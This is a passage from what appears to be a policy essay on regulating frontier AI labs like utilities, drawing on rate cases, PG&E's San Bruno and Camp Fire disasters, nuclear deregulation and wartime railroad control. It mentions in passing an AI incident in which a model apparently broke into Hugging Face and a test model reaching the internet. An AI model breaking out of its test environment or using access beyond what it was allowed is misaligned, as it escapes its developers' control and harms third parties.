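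The commission sets these figures in a proceeding called a rate case. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025) describe the process for American electricity and gas utilities in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*. The company submits its planned spending for the next few years, and the commission decides which costs are reasonable. It typically applies the costs of a single "test year" to the whole period, except for items it has agreed to update automatically, as many commissions do with fuel.

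Because the commission bases prices on costs in a test year, a lab can collect money for safety without spending it. If the lab reports $500 million of safety work in the test year and then cuts the work to $300 million, it keeps the other $200 million every year until the next rate case. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the California power company, collected money for pipeline safety and used some of it for other purposes. A commission can order a company to refund whatever it doesn't spend, but it then has to decide which expenses count as safety, which is hard when much of a lab's testing also helps it build better products. Conversely, if a lab discovers a new danger just after the commission has set its prices, the owners pay for any extra precautions until the next rate case, unless safety is among the costs that update automatically.

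Permission to charge customers for a cost also doesn't guarantee that a lab will recover it if those customers can leave. In the example, the additional $0.5 billion raises the lab's prices by about 6 percent. If customers respond by buying 6 percent less, the lab collects no more than before. An electric company rarely faces this problem because a household can't easily buy power from anyone else, but a lab's customers can switch to a foreign or open-weight model.

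A commission could reduce the loss by choosing prices carefully. *Regulation of natural monopoly* (Joskow 2007) explains two methods for covering fixed costs. One sets a higher markup for the customers who are least likely to cut their purchases. The other charges each customer a fixed fee for access and keeps the price of each unit close to its production cost. A lab with 10 million subscribers could recover $500 million through an annual fee of $50 each, without raising the price of additional questions. But light users may drop the service rather than pay the fee, and the first method charges more to customers with the fewest alternatives. Full recovery would therefore need either an exclusive franchise that customers could not escape or a payment from the treasury.

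### Why regulated companies favor capital

Under the formula, the firm recovers the cost of both salaries and equipment from customers, but it earns a return only on equipment. *Behavior of the Firm Subject to External Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) analyzes how a monopoly would respond to this difference and applies the result to the American telephone and telegraph industry.

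Their argument, in slightly different notation, starts with a firm that uses an amount of capital K and an amount of labor L. Each unit of labor costs a wage w. Investors require a yearly return m on each dollar of capital, which economists call the cost of capital. If the firm's revenue is R, its profit beyond what investors require is

π = R − wL − mK.

The commission limits what is left after wages to a fraction r of the firm's capital, where r is higher than m:

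R − wL ≤ rK.

A monopoly that could earn more than r without regulation will push against this limit. R − wL then equals rK, and putting that into the first equation gives

π = (r − m)K.

Profit now depends only on how much capital the firm holds. Saving on wages doesn't raise profit, because the commission passes the saving on to customers. Adding capital does, as long as the firm can still earn the permitted return on the larger total.

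The same equations show how far the firm goes. Let λ be the extra profit it would make if the commission let it collect one more dollar, a number between 0 and 1. When the firm has made its most profitable choice, the last dollar of wages brings in exactly one dollar of revenue, but the last dollar of capital brings in only

m − λ(r − m)/(1 − λ)

a year, which is less than m. With a permitted return of 10 percent, a cost of capital of 8 percent and λ at one half, the firm buys equipment until the last dollar brings in 6 cents a year, although it costs 8. A firm that wanted to produce the same output as cheaply as possible would stop earlier and hire more people instead.

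For a lab with those two rates, $1 billion of computers for safety testing would earn $100 million a year and cost investors $80 million, leaving $20 million. Spending $1 billion on safety researchers' pay would leave nothing. Suppose the lab could reduce risk equally well by buying those computers, which last five years, or by hiring researchers for $200 million a year. The lab would prefer the computers, even though they would cost customers $300 million in the first year ($200 million in depreciation and $100 million in return), compared with $200 million for the researchers.

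This preference grows with the life of the equipment. If the lab depreciates the computers evenly over five years, their value in the rate base shrinks quickly, and the lab earns $60 million above their cost. A billion-dollar building depreciated over forty years would earn it about $410 million. The formula therefore rewards buildings and power plants more than chips, and chips more than researchers. Some of that capital, such as isolated facilities where a model under test can't reach the internet, would improve safety. But a lab could also buy computers in the name of safety and use them to train a more capable model.

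All this assumes that the permitted return is higher than the cost of capital. It usually is for power companies, because regulators must let investors earn a competitive return for both legal and practical reasons (Talley and Azgad-Tromer 2017, *Utility of Finance*). A commission that isn't sure what return investors require will tend to err on the generous side. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that American commissions have approved returns on shareholders' money one to five percentage points too high over the past three decades. They also find that commissions often round approved returns to a whole number, though a fraction of a point can be worth millions of dollars.

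Nobody knows what return investors would require from a regulated lab, whose products go out of date within months. If they required 15 percent and the commission allowed 10, each billion dollars spent on test computers would earn $50 million a year less than investors required. The lab would then avoid buying equipment for safety or anything else.

Cutting the permitted return to exactly the cost of capital would not solve the problem either. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of lecture notes on the model, lists this supposed solution among several popular but false conclusions. The distortion is worst when the permitted return is just above the cost of capital, because a firm with a thin margin on each dollar needs more dollars of capital to make the same profit. When the two rates are equal, customers reimburse every cost, so the firm has no reason to prefer one way of working to another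 or to avoid waste. The notes add that more capital doesn't have to mean more output, since a firm may buy equipment that does nothing useful, a practice known as gold plating. A lab could do this with safety equipment, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

Waiting is even harder to fit into the formula. Commissions have traditionally admitted equipment to the rate base only once it is "used and useful" to customers. If a commission treated models the same way, a lab that spent $5 billion on training and then held the model back for three months of tests would earn nothing on it during those months. At a cost of capital of 8 percent, the delay would cost investors $100 million. The commission could avoid this penalty by admitting a model when training ends, but it would then reward labs for building models that might never be safe to sell.

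### How strong is the effect in practice?

In the 1970s, economists tested whether American power plants used too much capital and got conflicting results. Among the studies that Czamanski (1980) surveys, those by Courville, Spann and Petersen found excess capital, while Boyes found no clear sign of it. McKay (1978) criticized the early tests on electric companies, arguing that researchers first had to reconcile the simple model with how the industry actually worked. Comparing plants is difficult partly because they may differ in size, age and fuel as well as in how regulators treat them. Later reviewers judged the evidence quite weak.

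Dunkle Werner and Jarvis had better data, from four decades of rate cases covering all major American electricity and gas utilities. They compared each company with itself over time. When the gap between a company's permitted return on shareholders' money and an estimate of what shareholders required grew by one percentage point, its capital grew by 3 to 4 percent. A later version of the paper put the increase at 2 to 4 percent. They found no clear rise in total operating expenses, which fits the idea that companies expand the spending that earns a return but not other spending. In Averch and Johnson's formal model, however, capital should grow as the gap narrows, so the finding supports the everyday version of the argument better than theirs. Cause and effect could also run the other way, if a commission that wants more construction approves a higher return to pay for it.

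The effect isn't large in money terms. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that excessive returns cost American customers about $7.2 billion a year, of which about $1 billion comes from the capital companies added in response. Companies may also have bought some of that capital from other owners rather than building it. The same could easily happen in AI, where labs rent much of their computing from cloud companies. A regulated lab would have a reason to buy those machines, which would enlarge its rate base without increasing the total number of computers.

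The bias toward capital therefore seems less important for safety at a lab than how the formula treats pay. Full reimbursement removes the owners' reason to refuse a request for more safety researchers, but it doesn't encourage them to seek more themselves.

### Price caps and the temptation to cut quality

A price cap avoids the bias by separating what a company collects from what it spends. The commission fixes the price for several years and the company keeps whatever it saves, so it has no reason to buy equipment it doesn't need. But the company can also save money by offering a worse product at the same price.

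The economist Michael Spence analyzed the problem in 1975. A company that may not raise its price gains from better quality only through additional sales, however much its existing customers value the improvement. Suppose a lab has 10 million subscribers who pay a capped price of $20 a month. An improvement that would cost the lab $10 million a month is worth $2 a month to each subscriber, or $20 million in all. If the improvement would attract 200,000 new subscribers at a monthly profit of $10 each, the lab would earn $2 million from them but lose $8 million a month overall, so it doesn't make the improvement. If it could raise the price by $1.50, it would collect another $15 million a month from existing subscribers and go ahead.

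The economist Peter Forsyth makes a similar argument in a paper summarized in Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Quality of Service*. He adds that the incentive to provide too little quality is especially strong when the regulator also controls access prices, which one company pays to use another's network. The closest equivalent in AI is the price a lab charges for access to its API.

The results for American telephone service were more mixed. *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality* (Ai, Martinez and Sappington, 2004) covers the years 1991 to 2002, when many states replaced the older system with price caps or with rules that let companies share in higher earnings. Under the new rules, companies installed lines faster, customers reported fewer faults and satisfaction rose. But companies also missed more installation appointments and took longer to fix the problems customers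 reported. Under price caps, a company may improve service where doing so saves money (a line that rarely breaks needs fewer repairs) and neglect it elsewhere.

Regulators have responded by attaching quality targets to the price. Sappington (2005), in *Regulating Service Quality*, reviews the methods they use in electricity, telecommunications and water. In a typical scheme, the commission measures quality, for example by the minutes of lost supply per customer, and fines the company or lowers its permitted price when the result falls short. If the fine equals customers' losses from the shortfall, the company will improve quality whenever the improvement is worth its cost. A fine that takes a share of revenue can discourage improvement, because the company keeps less of the revenue from the sales that better quality attracts. A commission can also publish the results and let customers react.

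Labs already measure some kinds of safety that would suit such a scheme. Business customers care whether a model deletes files, leaks confidential documents or stops working for an hour. These failures happen often enough to be counted, and affected customers will complain.

Safety measures that protect third parties are different because, in Spence's terms, they don't bring in new sales or make customers willing to pay more. For example, no subscriber would have paid more for a model because its developer had kept it from breaking into Hugging Face. Under a price cap, every dollar spent on these measures comes out of profit, except for what it saves the lab in lawsuits and other losses of its own. Publishing a lab's safety record would do little to help, because that method relies on customers caring about the result.

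A fine could fill the gap in principle, but a commission can't easily base one on how often disasters occur. A lab with a 2 percent chance of disaster each year would still get through a decade without one 82 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for a lab with a 0.5 percent annual chance. If both labs went ten years without a disaster, the commission would learn almost nothing about which was more careful. It would have to fine labs for lesser failures, such as a test model that reached the internet or a skipped security check. That depends on labs reporting their own near misses, and a heavy fine would give them a reason not to look for any.

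One clear advantage of a permitted return over a price cap is that it can cover the cost of precautions customers don't value, as long as the commission requires them and then approves the spending.

### Prudence review without an agreed standard

Reimbursing a utility for every cost would invite waste, so commissions conduct prudence reviews to check whether each cost was reasonable enough for customers to pay. They usually ask what a competent manager would have done with the information available at the time. Commissions can use these reviews to protect customers from unnecessary spending, and also to make owners pay for their company's mistakes, as happened when nuclear plants ran far over budget.

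To answer that question, the commission needs an idea of good practice. When a power company asks for money to cut back trees, reviewers can look at engineering codes and at what neighboring companies do. Even then, the company knows much more than they do. *Incentive Regulation and Its Application to Electricity Networks* (Joskow, 2008) treats regulators as poorly informed about costs, managers' effort and quality of service. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis note that commissions are also short of money and financial expertise. They find that commissions that argue a case through to a formal decision tend to approve lower returns, though this may be because tougher commissions are more willing to take a case that far.

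Only some parts of AI safety have accepted standards of good practice. Published computer security standards cover access controls and the isolation of test systems, and they could help a reviewer judge some of the failures of summer 2026. Labs also commonly test models before release, though they choose many of the tests and decide what result is good enough. Alignment research has no comparable standard, and reviewers can't say how many researchers a prudent lab would employ if nobody knows which methods will control the next model.

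Evidence about a lab can be hard to judge, even for outside evaluators with extensive access. In the fall of 2026, METR, a research group that tests frontier models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain how to combine it.

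A commission could demand to see such evidence under seal. But a rate case also relies on consumer advocates and other outsiders to challenge the company's figures, and they couldn't do that without seeing the evidence. Labs also have a legitimate reason for confidentiality, because publishing a lab's methods could speed up its rivals, which a safety regulator would want to avoid. And since even METR's and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what the evidence meant, access alone might not settle whether a cost was prudent.

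Without a standard to apply, a commission might approve whatever a lab labels as safety, which would make gold plating easy, or it might refuse to pay for work that produced no visible result. Most research fails, so a commission that reimbursed only the successes would push labs toward familiar tests and away from uncertain work on alignment. Labs would also come to expect only partial recovery. If a lab expects the commission to reject four requests in ten, a $100 million project costs its owners $40 million on average.

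Regulators sometimes make up for what they don't know about a company by comparing it with similar ones. If four labs use 10 percent of their computing for safety and a fifth uses 2 percent, the regulator can ask the fifth why. But the comparison shows only what is normal, and all five may be using too little. It also requires several labs, so a government that merged them could no longer make it. The regulator's only source of information about good practice would then be the company it was supposed to judge.

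### Can rate cases keep up with AI?

A standard of good practice would also have to change as quickly as the models do. One common measure of their progress is the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, a model with a 50 percent horizon of one hour should succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

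At that rate, horizons would grow almost sevenfold during a ten-month rate case. If the commission then fixed prices for three years, horizons would grow about a thousandfold over that period. The trend may not last that long, but a safety budget can go out of date well before then. Evaluators learn little from one-hour tasks about a model that can work alone for a day, and longer tests take more computing and more time from the experts who check them. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face and both of its pauses in frontier training happened between July and the beginning of October 2026. A ten-month case that opened at the time of the break-in would have ended the following May.

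The doubling rate has held up under at least one independent check. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, though the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have timed stronger experts on the harder tasks, a source of error in the trend that the check could not rule out.

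Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and that the internal horizons were growing much more slowly. If Naam is right, commissions have more time than METR's figure implies, but probably not enough. Even if horizons took a year to double, they would grow eightfold in three years.

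Companies can also use delay to their advantage. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis find that utilities go longer between rate cases when the current return favors them and file sooner when it doesn't. A lab whose costs were falling would have an incentive to put off its next case, and customers might not object as long as prices fell a little too. Some economists see a benefit in delay because a company that can't immediately pass on its costs will try to reduce them, but a lab could do that by cutting its safety budget.

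A commission could speed up cost recovery by treating safety spending like fuel costs, letting labs charge customers for new precautions immediately and reviewing the spending later. This works for fuel because reviewers can compare a company's costs with the market price. Alignment research has no published market price, and a reviewer looking back after two years might judge the work by standards that didn't exist when the lab paid for it. A fixed schedule of rate cases, which Dunkle Werner and Jarvis recommend for power companies, would stop labs from choosing when reviews happen but would not make the reviews faster.

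The commission could also require a lab to get its safety plan and budget approved before each larger training run. Months of review would then delay the model instead of the precautions. This would be licensing rather than price regulation, and it would bring back the costs of delay that cost recovery was supposed to cover. Customers would wait longer for better models, and officials who feared falling behind China would press the commission to decide quickly.

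## Did regulated power companies spend enough on safety?

The power company PG&E, which supplies most of northern California, had what a regulated lab would need to recover its full costs: customers who couldn't leave, and a commission willing to let it charge them for safety work. Its equipment still killed eight people in 2010 and 84 in 2018. American nuclear plants offer a useful comparison because about half of them left rate regulation around 2000 while the rest stayed.

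### The San Bruno explosion

On September 9, 2010, a PG&E gas pipeline burst under a residential street in San Bruno, near San Francisco. The fire destroyed 38 homes, and PG&E took 95 minutes to shut off the gas. The pipe had contained a visibly bad weld since PG&E installed it in 1956. The flaw grew over the decades, and the weld gave way when poorly planned electrical work at a distant terminal raised the pressure. The federal accident report, the NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire*, also blames PG&E's inspection program, which missed the flaw, and the company's regulators. State and federal officials had exempted older pipelines from a pressure test that would probably have exposed the defect, and California's utility commission had not noticed how weak PG&E's inspections were.

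It was hard to establish whether PG&E had spent the safety money it collected. The commission's staff hired a consulting firm, Overland, to compare the company's spending with what its approved rates had allowed. In *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (2012), Overland's project manager defended the results against criticism from an expert hired by PG&E.

| PG&E's gas transmission and storage business | State's auditor | PG&E's expert |
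|---|---|---|
| Operations and maintenance, 1997–2010 | $40 million less than allowed | $19 million more |
| Capital spending, 1997–2010 | $117 million less than allowed | $262 million more |
| Revenue beyond what the permitted return required, 1999–2010 | $435 million | $480 million |
| Average return on shareholders' money, 1999–2010 | 14.3% | 14.6% |

The judge, Mark Wetzell, declined to choose between the two experts. In every year but one, the California Public Utilities Commission had approved a settlement that PG&E and the other parties had negotiated, instead of setting each part of the budget itself, so both experts had to work backward from the total to guess how much was for maintenance. PG&E's accounts also didn't separate safety from other expenses. According to the commission's *Presiding Officer's Decision* (2014), the experts largely agreed only about 2004, when the commission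 had ruled on the budget in detail and PG&E spent about $70 million less than the approved forecasts.

Wetzell then considered whether PG&E had spent enough to keep its pipelines safe, regardless of what its rates allowed. PG&E replaced 25 miles of transmission pipeline between 2000 and 2010, when an earlier program would have required 165. It cut its unionized maintenance workforce from 302 to 220 as the pipes grew older. It also reduced inspections with devices that travel inside a pipe from an average of 125 miles a year in 2005–2008 to 26 miles a year in 2009 and 2010. It relied more on a cheaper method that could not find defects in a pipe's seam, the kind of defect that caused the explosion. PG&E's engineers had wanted to use the internal devices on its more highly stressed lines, but a 2008 company review concluded that this was "not financially viable at current funding rates." Wetzell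 found that the cuts from January 2008 until the explosion were an unsafe practice and broke state law.

Yet the two experts agreed that the business was earning well above its permitted return, which ranged from 10.6 to 11.4 percent. PG&E could have afforded more inspections, but it had a financial reason not to pay for them, because between rate cases a company keeps what it doesn't spend.

PG&E's bonuses made matters worse. Until 2007, managers in its gas-distribution business received bonuses if their crews reported fewer leaks, according to a newspaper investigation cited in the Consumer Federation of California's *PG&E shorted gas-system safety, audit finds*. After the bonuses ended, PG&E had to inspect the whole system again, and crews reported nearly ten times as many high-priority leaks each year. A second Overland audit, covered by KPBS (2013), found that PG&E had collected about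 $50 million for this distribution network that it did not spend. PG&E disputed some of the findings and said that in recent years it had spent more than customers paid.

In April 2015 the California Public Utilities Commission imposed a then-record $1.6 billion penalty on PG&E over the San Bruno blast and ordered shareholders to pay all of it, the Los Angeles Times' *California regulators fine PG&E a record $1.6 billion in San Bruno blast* (2015) reported. The judges had proposed $1.4 billion, including a $950 million fine payable to the state. The commission's president, Michael Picker, proposed cutting the fine to $300 million and making shareholders pay for $850 million of new pipeline safety work. PG&E could not add most of that work to its rate base, so it would earn no profit on that portion (California Public Utilities Commission, 2015). Customers received a $400 million refund, and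 about $50 million went to other remedies.

The $1.6 billion penalty was large, but it came only after people had died. If the auditor's figures are right, PG&E held back $157 million over 14 years. Leaving aside interest and the victims' lawsuits, the cuts would have been profitable if they raised the chance of such a penalty by less than about 10 percentage points. Picker himself thought PG&E might be big enough to shrug off fines, according to ABC30's *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion*. Later that year, the California Public Utilities Commission considered a wider inquiry into PG&E's safety culture. Its draft order noted that accidents had continued even while the company faced more than $1 billion in possible penalties and was reorganizing to put safety first.

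### The Camp Fire

On November 8, 2018, a worn iron hook on a PG&E transmission tower broke, and the live line it held started a fire in the Sierra Nevada foothills. The fire reached the town of Paradise, seven miles away, in less than 90 minutes. It killed 84 people and destroyed about 18,800 buildings, according to the Butte County District Attorney's *The Camp Fire Public Report* (2020).

In December 2012, a tower on this line collapsed and dragged down four others. A PG&E engineer recommended inspecting the rest, but a grand jury found that nobody did. According to KPBS's summary of the jury's report, the jury also found that people without training or qualifications had carried out hasty inspections, and that PG&E routinely moved repair money into its capital budget so that customers would pay instead of shareholders.

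That last finding shows how the accounting rules discussed by Averch and Johnson can affect safety. Suppose PG&E could have replaced worn hooks for $1 million as maintenance or rebuilt the towers for $50 million as a capital project. If it had already used up its maintenance allowance, replacing the hooks would have reduced that year's profit by $1 million. If it had rebuilt the towers, it would have added them to its rate base and earned a return on them. A company in that position has a reason to put off small repairs until it can justify a large project, which leaves worn hooks in use longer.

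In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire, while still on probation for crimes connected with San Bruno. Prosecutors had considered charging individual employees but decided they lacked the evidence, KQED reported. The court could fine the company at most $3.5 million, but PG&E used bankruptcy to reach $25.5 billion in settlements of civil claims for the Camp Fire and other fires. So the company eventually bore a large share of the loss, but it had faced potential liability on that scale for years, and this had not led managers to inspect the towers.

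### How California redesigned the incentives

California courts hold power companies liable for property damage caused by their equipment, even when the companies have not been negligent. After the bankruptcy, investors were becoming reluctant to lend to companies that a single fire could ruin, but the companies needed to borrow to make their lines safer. In July 2019 the state passed AB 1054, which limited the companies' losses if they met certain conditions.

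To get the full protection, a company needs a safety certificate, which requires an approved plan for preventing fires and executive pay tied to safety performance, among other conditions. When the commission holds a prudence review after a fire, a company with a valid certificate is presumed to have acted prudently, as the NRDC's *California Enacts Major Utility Wildfire Reforms* explains. Its opponents then have to produce evidence that it did not.

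The law also created a $21 billion fund, about half of it from customers and half from the companies' shareholders. Milbank, a law firm, compares the fund to a line of credit that pays victims when claims exceed a company's insurance. If the commission later finds that the company was imprudent, the company has to repay the fund up to a limit, which the legislative tracker PolicyRisk gives as 20 percent of the shareholders' money invested in its transmission and distribution lines. The limit doesn't apply to a company that lacked a certificate or engaged in willful misconduct.

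Suppose a company has $20 billion of shareholders' money in its lines, and a fire causes $20 billion of claims beyond its insurance. The company repays nothing if the commission finds it was prudent. If it was imprudent, it repays $4 billion, or 20 percent of the loss, with a certificate, and could owe the whole $20 billion without one. The certificate could therefore save the company up to $16 billion after a bad fire, and the company has a stronger reason to keep it than to prevent the fire.

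The flaw in that exchange is that unsafe companies can get certificates too. Officials grant them mainly on the basis of plans, committees and pay policies, which are easier to check than the condition of thousands of towers. PG&E applied for one in 2020, the year it pleaded guilty. An opponent objected that a company convicted on 85 felony counts could hardly be in good standing on safety, but PG&E later received its certificate.

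The third part of the law requires the large utilities to invest $5 billion in safety without earning a return for shareholders, according to the California Senate analysis of the bill. This removes the companies' incentive to spend more than necessary, but also their incentive to do the work voluntarily, so the state has to order it. Each company must file a mitigation plan covering at least three years, according to the California Wildfire Fund's *Participating Utility Companies*.

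These plans set out how a company will keep its lines from starting fires, and the state checks the spending afterward. In 2020 the state hired the accounting firm Crowe to audit six utilities' wildfire spending, and the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (2021) published the results.

In January 2025 the Eaton fire killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings in and around Altadena, near Los Angeles. The federal government sued Southern California Edison, alleging that the company's equipment had started the fire. By September many experts feared that the $21 billion fund would run out, according to T&D World's *California Lawmakers Pass Bill That Will Add $18B to Wildfire Reserves* (2025). The legislature added $18 billion for later fires, with the three big utilities together paying at least $300 million a year from 2029. If claims from the 2025 fires exceed the original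 fund, the new law lets a company cover them with bonds that customers repay, though shareholders may have to pay some of the money back, according to a California Assembly analysis.

According to the California Senate (2025) analysis, lawmakers kept the rule against profits on safety equipment and extended it to another $6 billion in spending. The state has thus twice decided that customers should pay for safer lines without paying shareholders a profit on them. It has been less willing to make shareholders bear the full cost of a fire, because a bankrupt utility still has to supply power.

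California's utilities can also prevent fires by switching off their lines in dangerous winds, as PG&E did in October 2019, when it cut power to more than two million people. This costs the company little, because California sets a utility's revenue in advance and adjusts prices later if sales fall short. Most of the burden falls on the customers who lose power. A lab that withdraws a model has no such protection, so it loses the sales.

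### Nuclear plants that left rate regulation

Nuclear plants provide a test of whether stronger profit incentives make a dangerous business less safe. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies. The new owners sold electricity at market prices and could not pass their costs on to customers through approved rates. Some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety.

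*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at the plants that were sold with the change at those that were not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends common to both groups. In an invented example, emergency shutdowns fall from 2.0 to 1.0 a year at the sold plants and from 2.0 to 1.5 at the others. The method attributes only the extra fall of 0.5 to the sale. Using several measures, Hausman found that safety improved after the sales. The sold plants also generated more electricity.

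A likely reason is that an independent owner loses sales when a reactor breaks down, whereas under rate regulation customers may end up paying for the replacement power. Careful maintenance prevents both breakdowns and accidents, so an owner who maintains a reactor to keep it running also makes it safer.

PG&E also wanted profits, but a pipeline with a bad weld delivers gas normally until it bursts, so skipping an inspection doesn't interrupt sales. Hausman's result is evidence against the belief that profit-seeking always erodes safety, but it applies best to dangers that show up early as breakdowns. Much of the risk at a frontier lab is more like the pipeline's. For example, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not stop OpenAI's products from working.

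There are other reasons to be cautious about the study. Federal safety rules covered both groups of plants throughout, so it doesn't show what profit-seeking owners would do without them. Many of the buyers were specialists that ran several reactors, and their experience may explain part of the improvement. No study of this kind can measure the chance of a meltdown directly, because meltdowns are too rare. In a summary for a general audience, Hausman (2014) called for much more research and noted that the plants were aging and some might struggle to make money. An owner that expects to close a plant soon has less future income to protect.

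State commissions had earlier tried to reward output without giving up regulation. From 1988, for example, California paid PG&E for each kilowatt-hour that its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant produced, instead of reimbursing the plant's costs, as was usual. Other states set output targets for plants and attached bonuses or penalties. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, warned in 1991 that some of these schemes could tempt operators to keep a reactor running when they should shut it down. It was most concerned about sharp cutoffs and short measuring periods.

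Suppose a power company earns a $10 million bonus if its plant runs at 80 percent of capacity or more over the year. In late December the plant is on track for 80.1 percent when an operator notices a possible fault. Shutting down for a day to check would lower the figure by about 0.27 points and cost the company the whole bonus. If the company instead earned $2 million for each percentage point, the same shutdown would cost it about $550,000. Labs could create a similar problem by promising staff a large bonus for releasing a model by a certain date.

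### Why nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Another accident anywhere in the country could have turned the public and Congress against every nuclear operator. Nine months after the meltdown, the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Carter (Claims Journal, 2010).

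INPO sends teams to each plant to watch how people work. Its own staff lead the teams, which include experienced employees from other plants. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington research organization, describe the process as intrusive and aimed at excellence rather than compliance with regulations. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which makes it easier for employees to admit mistakes. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO takes the problem to the company's senior executives and then to its board. Some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that strengthened it.

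Competing companies seldom welcome this kind of scrutiny from one another. Nuclear operators had less to lose from it, since in 1979 most were regulated monopolies that served different areas and did not compete for customers. Their regulators also usually let them recover the cost of improvements. Insurance gave them another reason to care about one another's plants. Under federal law, if one reactor has an expensive accident, the owners of all the others can have to help pay the damages. Devanney, a blogger and critic of the NRC, argues that this made the companies one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure. INPO's ratings also affect what its members pay for coverage.

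INPO, the nuclear industry's own safety organization, relies on government power to back up its peer pressure. It had criticized management at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that top management was at fault, and senior executives left in 1988. Peer pressure worked much better once a regulator had closed the plant. When a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman said that the body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

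INPO's effect on safety is hard to measure because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. But INPO's inspectors had run similar plants themselves, so they could recognize good practice better than a rate commission could by reading a budget.

### What labs could copy

The easiest practice to copy is checking the work done as well as the money spent. After San Bruno, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission began to report how PG&E had spent the safety funding approved in its 2014 rate case, so that the parties to the next case could question the spending. The commission planned similar reports for the other large utilities. A lab's regulator could require separate accounts for safety from the start. It could also count units of work comparable to miles of inspected pipe, such as training runs in isolated systems or outside testers who examined a model before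 release. Alignment research has no such unit, and counting papers or experiments would reward quantity. Neither the regulator nor the lab should reward low numbers of reported problems, as PG&E's leak bonuses did.

An INPO for AI would be harder to build. Labs compete directly, and an engineer from a rival who watched a training run could learn valuable secrets. Permanent inspectors who don't work for any lab would reduce that problem, though they would need to keep up with methods that change within months. Labs also lose less when a rival has an accident. OpenAI's rivals did not have to stop training or pay damages after the break-in at Hugging Face. A shared insurance fund would change that if each lab's contribution depended on its inspection results, and so would a regulator that could halt training across the industry after a serious accident. The accord that the labs signed in September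 2026 provides for outside auditors but is not backed by such a fund or regulator.

A government could also suspend sales of a lab's models after a serious incident in testing, which would make hidden failures as costly to the lab as a shutdown is to a nuclear plant. If a lab earns $50 million a day, a 20-day suspension costs it $1 billion. If the chance of a suspension is 50 percent a year and a $200 million safety program would halve it, the program would save the lab an expected $250 million and be worth buying even if no customer cared about it. The threat of suspension would also give the lab a reason to hide incidents, so inspectors would need direct access to its records.

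The threat to shut down a lab is most credible when customers can turn to another one. California could fine PG&E, convict it and take it through bankruptcy, but it could not cut off power to northern California as a punishment. A government that merged its labs into a single utility that thousands of businesses depended on would face the same difficulty.

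## Did federal control make American railroads safer?

On December 28, 1917, the US government took control of most of the country's railroads and ran them for 26 months. It guaranteed the owners a fixed income and promised to return their companies after the war. The owners of a frontier lab under temporary government control would probably be in a similar position.

### The takeover and the guarantee

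The railroads were struggling before the United States entered the First World War in April 1917. By the end of 1916, they were short more than 114,000 freight cars, according to Financial History (2024). They had carried 32 percent more freight that year, but their revenue had grown by only 17 percent because regulators held down their rates. During 1917, goods for Europe piled up at Atlantic ports faster than ships could take them away. By the end of the year, about 180,000 more loaded cars than usual were standing on the eastern lines, according to *Report to the President* (McAdoo, 1918). Locomotives froze in old, undersized engine houses, and one railroad had 133 locomotives freeze at Philadelphia in nine days.

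Railroad managers asked the federal government to run the lines as a single system, according to Railway Age's *The Great Railroad War*. A 1916 army funding law already gave President Wilson the power to take over the railroads. He put his treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge of a new agency, the US Railroad Administration.

The Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918) set the financial terms the following March. Each company could receive a yearly payment equal to its average operating income in the three years to June 1917, an estimated $945 million for the whole system. The government would keep any income above that amount and cover any shortfall. It also had to return each railroad "in substantially as good repair" as when it took over, within 21 months of a peace treaty taking effect.

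For example, the owners of a railroad that had averaged $10 million a year in income over those three years received $10 million a year under federal control, whatever the railroad earned. If it earned $14 million, the government kept the extra $4 million, and if it earned $6 million, the government covered the $4 million shortfall. A wreck that cost $1 million in damaged trains and lost traffic therefore came out of public funds. In the spending model, the owners' share of loss borne fell close to zero while control lasted. They still cared about the condition of the property they would get back, because they stood to gain if the government maintained it generously and to lose if it let the track decay.

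The owners also lost control of daily operations. McAdoo made the officials who ran the trains give up their positions with the railroad companies, on the principle that "no man can serve two masters". Most of the senior officials were experienced railroad executives now on government salaries, so they gained nothing personally from higher profits. They needed their superiors' approval, and may also have wanted railroad jobs after the war.

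In June 1918, McAdoo gave these officials a declaration of policy that ranked the Administration's purposes. Winning the war came first, and "everything else must be subordinated" to it. Service to the public came second, and good relations with workers and customers third. Devices to "save life and labor" appeared under the fourth purpose, economy, alongside buying supplies cheaply and sending freight by shorter routes.

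### Who enforced the safety laws?

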